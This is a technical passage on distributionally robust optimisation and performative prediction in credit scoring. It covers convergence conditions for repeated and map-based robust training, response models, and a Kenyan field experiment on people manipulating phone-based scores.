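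DRO can also concentrate on the wrong people. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) tested Hashimoto and colleagues' method on three datasets without giving it anyone's race or sex, then measured the AUC for the worst-served group defined by those characteristics. Nobody could leave in these tests, so the results bear only on the first step of the argument.

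| Worst-group AUC | Ordinary training | DRO | DRO tuned for overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 |
| Law school | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 |

DRO clearly did worse on two of the three datasets, however it was tuned. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that on COMPAS it concentrated on noisy outliers. In a further test on the income data, they set the minimum group share to 20% and gave some records the wrong outcome. DRO's performance for women dropped substantially once more than 20% of records were wrong. DRO still performed well when they varied the share of women in the training data, which is the kind of change that departures cause.

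Noise could be especially harmful when a service retrains repeatedly. In the COMPAS experiment described earlier, DRO's accuracy fluctuated during training. *Contextures* (2025) adds that the training loss was stable, so the optimiser did not cause the fluctuation. If accuracy varied as much between deployed versions, a group might be well served by one version and driven away by the next.

Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using their method for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice or admissions. The people the opponent selects may not be the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination. In lending, the opponent may also simply select defaulters, as in the earlier example where DRO forecast 50% for everyone. The method is better suited to services such as autocomplete, where errors do less harm and users can easily leave.

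### When users can switch to a rival

Leaving harms users less if another service is better for them. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) studied several services that each reduce the average loss of their own users, while users move towards whichever service suits them. They proved that, except in finely balanced cases, each group of users is with a single service in any stable outcome.

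With users at −1 and 1, two ordinary services can specialise, one at each value, and everyone's loss falls to zero. If both services used DRO with an uncertainty set that included an even mix of the two groups, both would choose 0 and everyone would have a loss of 1. Protecting both groups within each service would then leave both worse off than specialisation.

Competition does not always help small groups. If there are more groups than services, some groups have to share a service, and a small group can be very badly served even when total loss is as low as possible. In simulations by Dean and colleagues that began with two services and 50 groups, total loss fell as services were added, but some groups ended up with a higher loss than before.

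## Robust training inside the feedback loop

Hashimoto and colleagues' service rebuilt its ambiguity set around its current users before every round, so it never had to anticipate all later changes at once. A lender whose applicants respond to its score can do the same with repeated DRO. It deploys a policy, records the resulting population, trains with DRO around those records and repeats. The lender doesn't need a model of how applicants respond, but it has to wait for new outcomes in every round.

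Map-based DRO starts instead from an estimate of the distribution map, which predicts the population that any policy would produce, and puts an ambiguity set around each prediction. The lender can then compare policies it has never deployed, as long as the estimate is reasonable.

### Refitting around each new population

If θₜ is the current policy, repeated DRO picks the θₜ₊₁ that solves

min over θ, max over Q in U(D(θₜ)): E_Q[ℓ(z; θ)]

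where U(D(θₜ)) is an ambiguity set around the population that θₜ produced. A policy is robustly stable if this step returns the same policy.

In the self-fulfilling coin example, μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.25, so applicants with many cards default with probability 1/2 + m, where m = 0.2 + 0.25θ. An opponent with δ = 0.1 lowers the recorded m by 0.1, so each round of DRO sets θₜ₊₁ = 0.1 + 0.25θₜ. Starting from 0, θ moves to 0.1, 0.125 and 0.131, and converges to 0.133. The performative risk there is 0.206, which is lower than the 0.215 after a single round of DRO but higher than the 0.179 that ordinary retraining reaches and the optimal policy's 0.17.

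The radius is much larger than these shifts require. The step from 0 to 0.1 moves the default probabilities by 0.025, the next step moves them by 0.006, and later steps shrink towards zero. Close to a stable policy, a refit causes almost no shift, so the radius protects only against sampling error and external shifts. If the lender shrank the radius to zero along with the steps, it would end at the ordinary stable policy.

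Repeated DRO can help when forecasts are self-defeating. With ε = −0.25 and δ = 0.033, it settles at the optimal policy, 0.133. The best radius equals the size of the population's response, whereas a single round of DRO needed twice that, because the new records used in retraining already reflect the response once. Too large a radius still increases risk. With δ = 0.1, the policy settles at 0.08 and has a risk of 0.228, compared with 0.224 for ordinary retraining.

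### When repeated DRO converges

Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extended the retraining theorem to divergence balls. The difficulty is that the opponent's worst-case population can move faster than the recorded one. They assume that it moves at most ω times as far, and prove that repeated DRO converges to a single robustly stable policy if

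ωε < γ/β

Here γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the worst-case risk instead of the loss itself.

These assumptions can fail in simple cases. Suppose there are two equally large groups of users at −1 and 1, the loss is squared, the chi-square radius is 0.25, and nobody responds to the policy. At θ = 0.01 the opponent puts 75% of the population at −1, and at θ = −0.01 it puts 75% at 1. The worst-case population has moved a Wasserstein distance of 1 while the recorded population has not moved, so no finite ω is large enough. The worst-case risk is 1 + θ² + |θ|, which has a kink at zero, so it isn't smooth either. DRO still converges immediately, because it picks θ = 0 in every round. Peet-Pare and colleagues say they do not know what would make their assumptions true, and suggest that a different proof might not need smoothness.

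Another of their examples shows that repeated DRO can diverge. A 20% minority and an 80% majority both respond to a forecast θ of their average value. The minority's average moves to 2θ and the majority's to θ/2.

1. Ordinary retraining picks the overall average, 0.2 × 2θ + 0.8 × θ/2 = 0.8θ. The forecast shrinks by a fifth each round and approaches zero.
2. DRO with a chi-square radius of 4 can put all the weight on either group, so it picks the midpoint between them, 1.25θ. The forecast grows by a quarter each round without limit.

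The population's sensitivity is 0.8, which is below γ/β (1 for squared loss), so this case meets the convergence condition for ordinary retraining. DRO diverges because it gives extra weight to the group that responds more strongly. With the group sizes swapped, DRO behaves almost as before, but ordinary retraining multiplies the forecast by 1.7 each round and diverges faster than DRO, so neither method is safer in general.

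Jia and colleagues call the assumptions about smoothness and the worst-case population unrealistic. They also object that a divergence ball cannot guarantee coverage because it cannot contain any continuous distribution. That objection applies to a ball centred on a finite sample, but the theorem's ball is centred on the whole population. Even for a ball centred on a sample, as explained earlier, the cap on risk can hold when the population lies outside the ball.

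Their own theorem starts from ambiguity sets whose worst-case risk equals the average loss plus a penalty r(θ) that does not depend on the data. Some Wasserstein balls have this property. If the penalty is κ-strongly convex, repeated DRO converges when

ε < (γ + κ)/β

The penalty adds κ to the curvature of the objective, so a given change in the data moves the best policy less. Convergence no longer requires the loss itself to be strongly convex, as long as γ + κ is positive. For suitable losses, each round is also a convex program that standard software can solve.

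The theorem does not cover the sets that most clearly distinguish DRO from regularisation. For instance, the penalty from a small chi-square ball depends on the spread of the losses, which changes whenever the population does. Convergence is therefore harder to prove when DRO protects groups by reweighting them than when it amounts to an ordinary penalty.

In their work on Wasserstein sets with a Lagrangian relaxation, Wang and colleagues do not fix a radius. They charge the opponent a price λ(θ) for each squared unit of distance that it moves a case, and the price may vary with the policy. Each round works as follows:

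1. Deploy θₜ and collect records.
2. For each record, find the altered version that gives θₜ the highest loss after paying the charge.
3. Choose θₜ₊₁ to minimise the loss on the altered records, less the charge.

Step 3 holds the opponent's choice fixed, much like the shortcut that made the policy alternate forever in Jin and colleagues' counterexample. Wang and colleagues rule out such jumps by assuming that the loss minus the charge is strongly concave in the altered record. Each record then has one worst version, which changes smoothly with θ. If the loss itself is not concave in the record, the charge must be high enough to meet this assumption, which limits how much robustness the lender can ask for. Wang and colleagues also analyse a method that needs less computation because it takes one gradient step per round, and show that errors in step 2 leave the policy in a neighbourhood of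 the stable one.

| Set around each new population | Sufficient condition for convergence |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary retraining) | ε < γ/β |
| Divergence ball | ωε < γ/β, with γ and β taken from the worst-case risk |
| Set equivalent to a fixed penalty | ε < (γ + κ)/β |
| Wasserstein-2 with a price, full refit | Aε + B < γ |
| Wasserstein-2 with a price, gradient step | Aε < γ and a small enough step |

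In the last two rows, γ is the curvature of the loss minus the charge, and A and B depend on the price and on the smoothness of the loss.

These conditions can differ greatly even for the same worst-case risk. In Miller and colleagues' example, every case has the value z = εθ and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Subtracting λ from the opponent's objective for each squared unit of shift in z adds θ²/(4λ) to the worst-case risk, which is a penalty with κ = 1/(2λ). At λ = 1, the penalty theorem allows any ε below 1.5, while the theorem for a full refit requires ε below 0.5. The refit multiplies θ by ε − 0.5 each round, so it also converges for any ε below 1.5, and the stricter condition is not necessary here.

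### An ordinary penalty has the same effect

A lender could get the higher limit of (γ + κ)/β without DRO by adding the same penalty to ordinary retraining, because the penalty's extra curvature makes retraining converge. Both methods would minimise the same function in every round and produce the same sequence of policies.

Many DRO problems do not supply that curvature. For a linear score, the common Wasserstein-1 ball around applicants' features adds a penalty of ρ‖θ‖, which grows linearly as θ moves away from zero, so κ is zero and the limit on ε stays at γ/β. Jia and colleagues obtain a squared penalty, with κ = 2ρ for logistic loss, from a larger set that lets the opponent alter both the features and a matrix that multiplies θ twice in the score. In a linear credit score, this matrix is zero for every applicant, and no change to an applicant's record can make it nonzero. The lender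 would therefore do better to treat this penalty as regularisation and tune it accordingly.

Retraining may converge to a bad policy. In Miller and colleagues' example with ε = 1.25 and policies θ between −10 and 10, the performative risk is −0.75θ², so the best policies are −10 and 10 and the worst is 0. Ordinary retraining multiplies θ by 1.25 each round, so from any starting point except 0 it reaches one of the best policies. Adding a penalty with κ = 0.5 raises the theorem's limit but reduces the factor to 0.83, so the policy converges to 0, the worst one.

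Jia and colleagues also show that the robustly stable policy's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest possible worst-case risk by at most 2ε²L²/(γ + κ), where L is again the most the loss can change per unit change in the case. A larger κ tightens this bound. But the bound compares policies by the robust objective, which takes the worst case around the population each policy produces, rather than by performative risk. In the coin example with δ = 0.1, the robustly stable policy is 0.133 and the policy with the lowest worst-case risk is 0.2, while the performatively optimal policy is 0.4. If the lender raised δ to 0.2, the first two policies would both be 0, so there would be no gap between them, but neither would use any information about the applicant.

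### Simulated borrowers

All three groups of researchers tested repeated DRO on the credit data that Perdomo and colleagues used. The records are real, but the changes in applicants' features are simulated as described earlier, and their outcomes stay the same.

Peet-Pare and colleagues used 18,358 records, half of them from people in financial distress, and let three of the ten features change in response to the model. Over 30 rounds, ordinary retraining and chi-square DRO behaved similarly except at ε = 1, where only DRO converged fully. Both converged at the smallest ε, stayed near a fixed policy at ε = 10, and failed to converge at ε = 100.

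Jia and colleagues compared DRO with ordinary retraining over 50 rounds and 50 trials, using only 200 training records and about 3,600 test records. DRO had little advantage when ε was small but consistently did better when ε was large. It also converged faster, though it still diverged when ε was too large. Their description of the loss for ordinary retraining includes no penalty, so the experiment appears to compare regularised with unregularised logistic regression. A small training set favours regularisation even when nobody responds to the model. The 2025 conference version adds experiments in revenue management and portfolio choice and reports significant gains there too.

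Wang and colleagues found that full refits settled within 20 rounds for ε up to 100, while the gradient version was slower and oscillated at ε = 100. When they compared DRO with ordinary training, DRO's accuracy after applicants had responded rose with ε. They suggest that the robust policy pushes applicants into positions where a linear score can more easily separate defaulters from repayers.

That explanation is doubtful because every applicant moves by the same amount, which leaves the distances between defaulters and repayers unchanged. Changing the score's intercept, the constant added for everyone, undoes the shift exactly. The classifiers also trained on a deliberately perturbed copy of the data, so some of DRO's advantage over ordinary training may come from handling that perturbation.

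The same fact limits what we can learn from the convergence tests. With a free, unpenalised intercept, exact retraining on the full population would find the same feature weights every time and change only the intercept, so it would settle after two refits for any ε. The failures at large ε must therefore come from something else, such as a penalised intercept, incomplete optimisation or sampling noise. A harder test would let applicants respond by different amounts, for example because some can close spare cards more easily than others.

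### Two groups of applicants

The real credit data in these experiments had no group labels, so Peet-Pare and colleagues built a synthetic population to study fairness. Each applicant has ten features, five of which respond to the policy. The minority's features average 0.8, compared with 1 for the majority. Half of each group is qualified, but each group has its own cut-off for who counts as qualified, and no single linear rule suits both.

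| Accuracy after 30 rounds | Ordinary, ε = 0.01 | DRO, ε = 0.01 | Ordinary, ε = 0.5 | DRO, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.893 | 0.687 | 0.898 | 0.738 |
| Minority | 0.540 | 0.670 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| Everyone | 0.834 | 0.684 | 0.838 | 0.725 |

Ordinary retraining was barely better than guessing for the minority. DRO almost closed the accuracy gap between the groups at ε = 0.01, but mostly by becoming less accurate for the majority. The intended split was 80/20, though the overall accuracies imply five majority applicants for every minority one. At that ratio, among 1,200 applicants, DRO would decide 26 more minority cases correctly than ordinary retraining and 206 fewer majority cases. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on how much a wrong decision harms each group, and a lender may reasonably reject it.

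Ordinary retraining's results barely change with ε, which suggests that the gap comes from the conflict between the groups and not from the feedback. The experiment therefore shows that DRO's usual trade-off persists under repeated deployment, but it gives little evidence that DRO handles the population's response better than ordinary retraining does. Ordinary retraining did not converge at any ε in this test, and DRO converged only at 0.01. In the runs that did not converge, the policies kept moving within a small range while their accuracy held steady.

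DRO also needed a suitable setting to protect the minority. In a related test where the population did not respond to the model, Peet-Pare and colleagues chose the dual threshold η so that both groups had similar accuracy in an 80/20 population. With the same threshold in a 60/40 population, accuracy was 87% for the minority and 67% for the majority. As in Zhai and colleagues' experiments, choosing a good setting required group labels.

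### A set around the predicted response

Repeated DRO cannot steer towards a better population because it treats each recorded population as given. Map-based DRO can. Let D̂(θ) be the lender's prediction of the population that policy θ would produce. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start from the problem that such predictions are inevitably wrong to some degree, so the policy that looks optimal under D̂ may be far from the true optimum. They propose the policy that does best when the true response can differ from the prediction. With a KL ball, the problem is

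min over θ, max over Q with KL(Q, D̂(θ)) ≤ ρ: E_Q[ℓ(z; θ)]

The centre of the set now moves as the lender compares policies, which gives the same robust objective that Jia and colleagues use to define their optimal policy. They refit the policy repeatedly, which requires data only from the deployed policy but leads to a stable point, whereas map-based DRO searches for the optimum directly.

A ball around the predicted population can also use a much smaller radius than one around the old records. Suppose that the old score ignored cards, the new one adds 0.05 per card, and the lender predicts that each applicant will close one card, but they actually close 1.2 cards each. A Wasserstein-1 ball around the old records needs a radius of 1.2 cards to guarantee covering the new population, while a ball around the prediction needs only 0.2. The earlier reasons for choosing one distance over another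 still apply.

Xue and Sun show how to rewrite the robust problem as an ordinary performative one with an extra variable. For the KL ball, the dual formula given earlier turns it into

min over θ and λ > 0: λρ + λ ln(average of e^(ℓ/λ) over D̂(θ))

The lender can then alternate between the two variables:

1. Hold λ fixed and choose θ to minimise the average of e^(ℓ/λ) over D̂(θ). This is a performative risk with a different loss, so any method for finding a performatively optimal policy applies.
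2. Hold θ fixed and find the best λ by searching over a single number.
3. Repeat until the objective stops falling.

If the lender solves each step exactly, the worst-case risk never rises. The procedure can still stop at a local minimum, because performative risk may be non-convex even when the loss is convex. In step 1, the lender must also account for how θ changes the predicted population. Repeated DRO omits that effect, which makes each round easier to solve but is also why it stops at a stable policy.

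Operations researchers study the same structure, which they call decision-dependent ambiguity sets. For example, a firm may expect a new warehouse to raise demand nearby, so the set for a plan with the warehouse has a higher mean demand than the set for a plan without it. Jia and colleagues survey applications including facility location, nurse staffing and strengthening structures. In some older work, the decision affects what the planner learns and when. In Goel and Grossmann's work on oil and gas fields, for instance, a company finds out how large a field is only after investing in it.

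These planners usually specify how the distribution depends on the decision, and their main difficulty is computation. Nohadani and Sharma showed that robust optimisation with decision-dependent sets is NP-complete in general. Basciftci and co-authors obtained an exact mixed-integer linear program for facility location, but such programs can take very long to solve when there are many yes-or-no choices. Jia and colleagues propose repeated refitting to avoid this difficulty, since each round uses a fixed set. A planner who already has a credible map from decisions to distributions would save computation this way, but would give up the search for the optimal plan.

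### How errors in the map matter

The advantage of knowing the response is easy to see in the coin example. Suppose that the lender's map is correct and that it guards against errors of up to δ in the predicted m. The opponent lowers m to μ + εθ − δ, which gives a worst-case risk of

1/4 − 2(μ − δ)θ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

With δ = 0.02, the lowest value is at θ = 0.36, where the performative risk is 0.171. The optimal policy has a risk of 0.17, so robustness raises the risk very little. Near θ = 0.36, this δ corresponds to a KL radius of about 0.0012.

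Repeated DRO with δ = 0.1 had a risk of 0.206, but part of that difference comes from its larger radius. When repeated DRO also uses δ = 0.02, it settles at 0.24 and has a risk of 0.183. The rest of the advantage comes from the map, which the lender uses to anticipate that stronger forecasts will make defaults easier to predict.

Xue and Sun prove guarantees for the robust policy when the assumed map is wrong, and in their experiments this policy had advantages over the one optimal for that map. A simple version of such a guarantee takes two steps to prove. Let W(θ) be the worst-case risk around D̂(θ), let θ_R be the policy with the lowest W, and let θ* be the true performative optimum.

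1. If the set around D̂(θ_R) contains the true population D(θ_R), then PR(θ_R) ≤ W(θ_R).
2. Because θ_R has the lowest worst-case risk, W(θ_R) ≤ W(θ*).

The robust policy's performative risk therefore exceeds the minimum by at most W(θ*) − PR(θ*). This bound requires coverage only at the policy the lender deploys, so it holds even if the map is badly wrong elsewhere. It is small if the set is small and the map predicts the risk of the true optimum well. For the coin with δ = 0.02, the bound is 0.016 and the actual excess is 0.0008.

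A lender that has deployed several policies can compare the population each produced with the map's prediction and use the largest error as the radius. But errors often grow as the policy moves away from those already tried, so this radius may be too small for a new policy. For example, suppose the lender's map uses ε = 0.25 when the true value is 0.15. A trial at θ = 0.2 shows an error of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 in m, so the lender sets δ = 0.02 and picks θ = 0.36. The error there is 0.036, which exceeds δ, so the population is outside the set.

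A radius that grows with the distance from past policies would avoid this. If the lender allows for an error of 0.1θ, the worst-case risk becomes 1/4 − 0.4θ + 0.7θ². This equals the true performative risk, so the lender finds the optimal policy, 0.286. The match is exact only because the error is adverse and the lender knows its size. (A lender with the trial data would normally correct the map too.)

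The following table shows the results when the lender plans with ε = 0.25 but the true value may differ. Ordinary retraining and repeated DRO do not use the map, so their final policies depend on the true value.

| Performative risk | True ε = 0.25 | True ε = 0.15 | True ε = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training once | 0.190 | 0.198 | 0.230 |
| Ordinary retraining | 0.179 | 0.195 | 0.224 |
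| Repeated DRO, δ = 0.1 | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.228 |
| Best policy for the map, no robustness | 0.170 | 0.202 | 0.330 |
| Map-based DRO, δ = 0.02 | 0.171 | 0.197 | 0.300 |
| Map-based DRO, δ = 0.04 | 0.173 | 0.194 | 0.276 |
| Map-based DRO, δ = 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.198 | 0.230 |

A little robustness makes the map usable when it has the right sign but overstates the response. With δ = 0.04, the lender gives up 0.003 if the map is right and saves 0.008 if the true ε is 0.15. Ordinary retraining does nearly as well in the second case, but only after several deployments.

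A map with the wrong sign is much more dangerous. The lender strengthens its forecasts because it expects them to be self-fulfilling, when they are actually self-defeating. Without robustness, its risk is 0.33, compared with 0.25 from forecasting 50% for everyone. A radius of 0.1 is large enough to cover this mistake, but it produces the same policy, θ = 0.2, as ordinary training without any map.

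## Learning the population's response and the incentive to steer it

A lender can learn most directly whether its forecasts are self-fulfilling or self-defeating by deploying different policies and comparing the results. With that evidence it may not need DRO, because it can look for the policy that does best once applicants have responded. But this approach requires data that DRO does not need. Another drawback is that a lender that knows how its forecasts influence people can use that influence to lower its loss.

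### Fitting a response model

Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, describe a procedure with three steps:

1. Deploy policies θ₁, …, θₙ, drawn at random from a wide range, and record one case produced under each.
2. Choose a family of distribution maps with an unknown parameter, and fit that parameter to the n pairs of policy and case.
3. Find the policy with the lowest performative risk under the fitted map. This step needs computation but no new data.

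Suppose the fitted map misjudges the performative risk of every policy by at most e. The chosen policy's estimated risk is no higher than the true optimum's, so its actual risk is at most 2e above the minimum. Lin and Zrnic split e into misspecification error and statistical error. Misspecification error comes from choosing a family that does not contain the true map, and it remains however much data the lender collects. Statistical error shrinks as 1/√n for a broad class of problems.

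Methods that assume no particular form for the response avoid misspecification error but learn much more slowly. Lin and Zrnic cite a bandit algorithm, which learns by trying options and observing how they perform, whose excess risk shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)) for n cases and d parameters. With ten parameters, halving the excess risk takes 2,048 times as many cases, whereas halving the statistical error of a response model takes four times as many.

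A wrong model can still lead to a good policy. In one of Lin and Zrnic's examples, the lender would publish a single forecast θ, and the outcome would be 1 with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². The fitted model leaves out the squared term. If μ and η are both 0.1 and the trial policies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted model leads to a forecast of 0.635, close to the true optimum of 0.634.

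The guarantee can be too weak to be useful. If 90% of applicants respond as the model predicts and 10% respond arbitrarily, Lin and Zrnic's bound allows an excess risk of 0.4 for losses between 0 and 1, even with unlimited data. That is more than the total squared-error risk of forecasting 50% for everyone, which is 0.25.

The chosen family can also exclude the population's true response. Lin and Zrnic describe a family for self-fulfilling forecasts, in which each outcome matches the prediction with some extra probability between 0 and 1. If forecasts are self-defeating, the best fit in this family is an extra probability of zero. The lender would then conclude that applicants do not respond and return to ordinary training.

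### How much the policy has to vary

Collecting the data is harder for a lender than fitting the model. In the coin example, applicants with many cards default with probability 1/2 + 0.2 + εθ, and the true ε is 0.25. If the lender offers half its applicants θ = 0 and the other half θ = 0.4, it needs about 1,850 cases to estimate ε with a standard error of 0.05. An error of 0.05 in either direction would raise its final risk by at most 0.005. If the lender is only willing to compare θ = 0 with θ = 0.04, it needs about 208,000 cases for the same precision.

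Comparing policies by their observed losses alone takes even more data. The performative risk is 0.170 at θ = 0.4 and 0.175 at θ = 0.3, and telling these apart takes about 26,000 cases under each policy. A response model needs fewer because it uses the recorded outcomes as well as the average loss. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that performative prediction has this advantage over an ordinary bandit problem because each deployment reveals a whole distribution.

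Running the policies side by side also separates the response from external shifts, because a recession affects both groups of applicants. But the comparison requires each applicant to respond only to the policy they face. If applicants exchange advice online, someone scored under one policy may react to the other, and the estimated response will be too small.

### Modelling why people respond

A lender can run fewer trials if it models applicants' motives. Strategic classification, like the credit simulations, assumes that applicants weigh a better score against the cost of changing their features. The lender estimates these costs, works out how applicants would respond to any policy, and picks the policy with the lowest loss after they respond. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, caution that people are unlikely to respond exactly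 as such a model predicts, or to all have the same benefits and costs.

Differences between people are in fact the main reason that manipulation harms a linear score. As the previous section explained, the lender can cancel a uniform shift by changing the intercept. Suppose instead that the lender wants to predict y, which equals a single feature x with variance 1. It uses the score βx plus an intercept, and each applicant raises x by gβ, where g measures how easily that applicant can change it. If g also has variance 1 and is unrelated to x, the lender's loss after the response is

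(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the loss from using too little of the feature, and the second comes from differences in people's ability to manipulate it. Ordinary training on unmanipulated data gives β = 1 and a loss of 1, which is no better than ignoring the feature. Retraining settles at β = 0.68 with a loss of 0.32. The best policy is β = 0.59, with a loss of 0.29.

A well-chosen regularisation penalty would find the same policy when there is only one feature, but with several it may shrink the wrong ones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates two features, one of them more predictive but easier to manipulate. LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, dropped the feature that was harder to manipulate first, because it was less predictive in the original data. A Wasserstein ball that measured both features on the same scale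 would have a similar weakness. The lender could set the distances to match the costs of manipulation, but would then need the same cost data as a strategic model.

In another of their simulations, ordinary least squares had a squared error of 0.25 on the training data and 4,198 after people responded. Retraining kept switching between policies with high and low weight on the most manipulable feature and had not settled after 1,000 rounds. The strategic model had an error of 7.27 on the training data and 6.86 after people responded. They chose the parameters to show manipulation doing great damage, and they gave the strategic model the true distribution of manipulation costs.

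Manipulation sometimes makes a feature more predictive. This happens when reliable borrowers can change the feature more easily than unreliable ones can, and the best policy may then give it more weight.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that resembled those of Kenyan digital lenders, which score applicants by how they use their phones. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to predictions of their income, intelligence and other characteristics. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts.

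Each week, the researchers assigned every participant a rule at random:

- In control weeks, the payment did not depend on phone use.
- In weeks with a simple rule, the payment depended on a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. These weeks revealed how costly each behaviour was to change.
- In weeks with a complex rule, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they had a high income. Some rules came from LASSO and others from the strategic model. Some participants saw the formula and a calculator showing what they would earn, while others learned only what the app was trying to guess.

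An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), adds that the researchers used focus groups to find effective ways to change each behaviour. They then discussed these methods with every participant at enrolment, to simulate what people would eventually learn on their own.

Participants responded to the incentives, and some behaviours were much easier to change than others. The estimated effect on texts sent was 49 times the effect on the number of people called during working hours, although both estimates were imprecise. People at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate found it about twice as easy as those at the 10th.

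The LASSO rule for income paid 0.63 shillings per outgoing call and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The strategic model kept most of the payment for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.11, because people could easily manipulate the number of texts they sent.

The researchers measured the gap between what each rule paid and what it should have paid, given the person's actual characteristics.

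| Root mean squared error, $ | LASSO | Strategic model |
|---|---|---|
| Income, formula secret | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| Income, formula disclosed | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| All characteristics, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| All characteristics, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When the formula was disclosed, the strategic model reduced the error by 11% across all characteristics, which was statistically significant. For income alone, the reduction was 5%, which could easily be due to chance because each disclosed income rule covered at most 90 person-weeks. Phone use also explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so manipulation could not make the income predictions much less accurate.

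Björkegren and colleagues also report how much disclosing a rule increases its error. Disclosing the LASSO formula raised the error by 23%. A disclosed strategic rule had an error 9.3% higher than the secret LASSO rule and 11% higher than its own secret version.

### What the simulations missed

The credit simulations in earlier sections assume that every applicant knows the policy and responds by the same amount. In Kenya, when the formula was secret, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that reduced the payment, apparently because people guessed wrongly what the app rewarded. When they saw the formula, 75% of the changes went in the rewarded direction. A lender's sensitivity ε therefore depends on what applicants know, and an estimate made while the formula is secret may be far too low after a leak.

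The experiment also exposed errors in the strategic model. For the disclosed LASSO rules, the model predicted an error of $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. For its own rules, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. The model's rules did perform better, but a lender relying on the model alone would have greatly overestimated the benefit of switching to them.

Survey data, which are cheaper than experimental data, may be enough to get much of the gain. The 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* reports rules based on a survey in which people guessed how others would respond to payments. It uses the experimental estimates to predict how these rules would perform. The survey-based rule achieved about four-fifths of the experiment-based rule's improvement over LASSO for income, but none of it for intelligence.

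The experiment shows that modelling the response can beat a conventional penalty when real people respond. No participant faced a DRO policy, so the experiment cannot show whether strategic modelling beats DRO. It also cannot show how a policy affects repayment, because the app made no loans.

*How Borrowers Respond to Dynamic Incentives?* indicates that, in digital credit, the way a lender manages existing borrowers can also affect repayment. Repeat borrowers who received larger increases in loan size had substantially lower default rates. This fits the explanation that experienced borrowers see a larger loan as a sign of more credit to come, and repay to keep their access to it. A model in which applicants change only their features would miss this response, because the outcome itself changes.

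### Responses that build up over time

The Kenyan rules changed weekly, but borrowers may take years to adapt to a credit score. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, lets the next population depend on the current one as well as on the policy. In one version, a share δ of the population responds to the new policy in each round, while the rest stays as it was. In another, groups respond to policies from different rounds because news reaches them at different speeds.

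A short trial will then underestimate the response. In the coin example with δ = 0.3, the lender would measure an ε of 0.075 after one round, although the eventual value is 0.25. Using a response model with that estimate, it would choose θ = 0.235 instead of 0.4, and its long-run risk would be 0.184 instead of 0.170. It would have to keep the trial policies in place for about seven rounds to see 90% of the response.

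Retraining also needs a stricter condition to converge. Brown and colleagues use ε to bound the effect of both the policy and the previous population, and prove that retraining settles if

ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β

When γ and β are equal, ε must be below 0.5, whereas a population without memory allows any value below 1. Retraining fails above 0.5 in one of the paper's examples, so the stricter condition is necessary. In the paper's credit simulations, strong responses produced repeating cycles.

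*Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* describes an algorithm for populations that keep evolving. Each update has one part that adapts the decision to the latest data and another that accounts for how the decision will change the population in the long run. The second part requires an estimate of how sensitive the long-run population is to the decision, but not a complete model of how the population evolves.

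### When a policy changes the rules of a decision process

In performative reinforcement learning, the deployed policy can change both the rewards and the transition probabilities. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* cites Mandal and co-authors, who look for a stable policy, meaning one that is best under the rewards and transition probabilities it produces.

As in forecasting, a stable policy may be a poor one. In the earlier fee example, 16.7% of customers were late in the long run when the lender charged late fees, and waiving the fees raised the share who fall behind each month from 10% to 15%. Suppose that the waiver also raises the monthly catch-up rate from 50% to 60%, and that the lender wants as few late customers as possible. Under the waiver, 20% of customers are late in the long run, compared with 14.3% if they had not become less careful.

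The lender now has records in which 15% of customers fall behind. If it treats that rate as fixed, it will calculate that 23.1% of customers would be late if it brought back the fee, so it keeps the waiver. The waiver is therefore stable, even though charging the fee would be better. Charging the fee is not stable, because the waiver looks better on the records collected while the fee is charged.

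A robust decision process with a fixed ambiguity set leads to the same mistake. Suppose the set allows 10% to 20% of up-to-date customers to fall behind, with or without the fee. In the worst case, 28.6% of customers are late with the fee and 25% without it, so the robust lender also waives the fee. No more than 25% are then late, but waiving the fee is still the worse policy.

### Why accuracy rewards influence

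Hardt and Mendler-Dünner name two ways to lower performative risk, one for each of its two parts. Learning fits the current population better, and steering moves the population to a distribution that permits a lower loss. A response model lets the lender do both, and the objective does not distinguish between them.

The self-fulfilling coin shows how steering works. For each policy, the table gives the forecast for the many-card group, that group's default rate after it responds, and the gap in default rates between the two groups. The figures are calculated directly from the earlier formulas and are not a published result.

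| Policy | Forecast | Actual default rate | Gap between groups | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for everyone, θ = 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.250 |
| DRO, θ = 0.1 | 60% | 72.5% | 0.45 | 0.215 |
| Ordinary training, θ = 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.190 |
| Stable policy, θ = 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| Optimal policy, θ = 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.170 |

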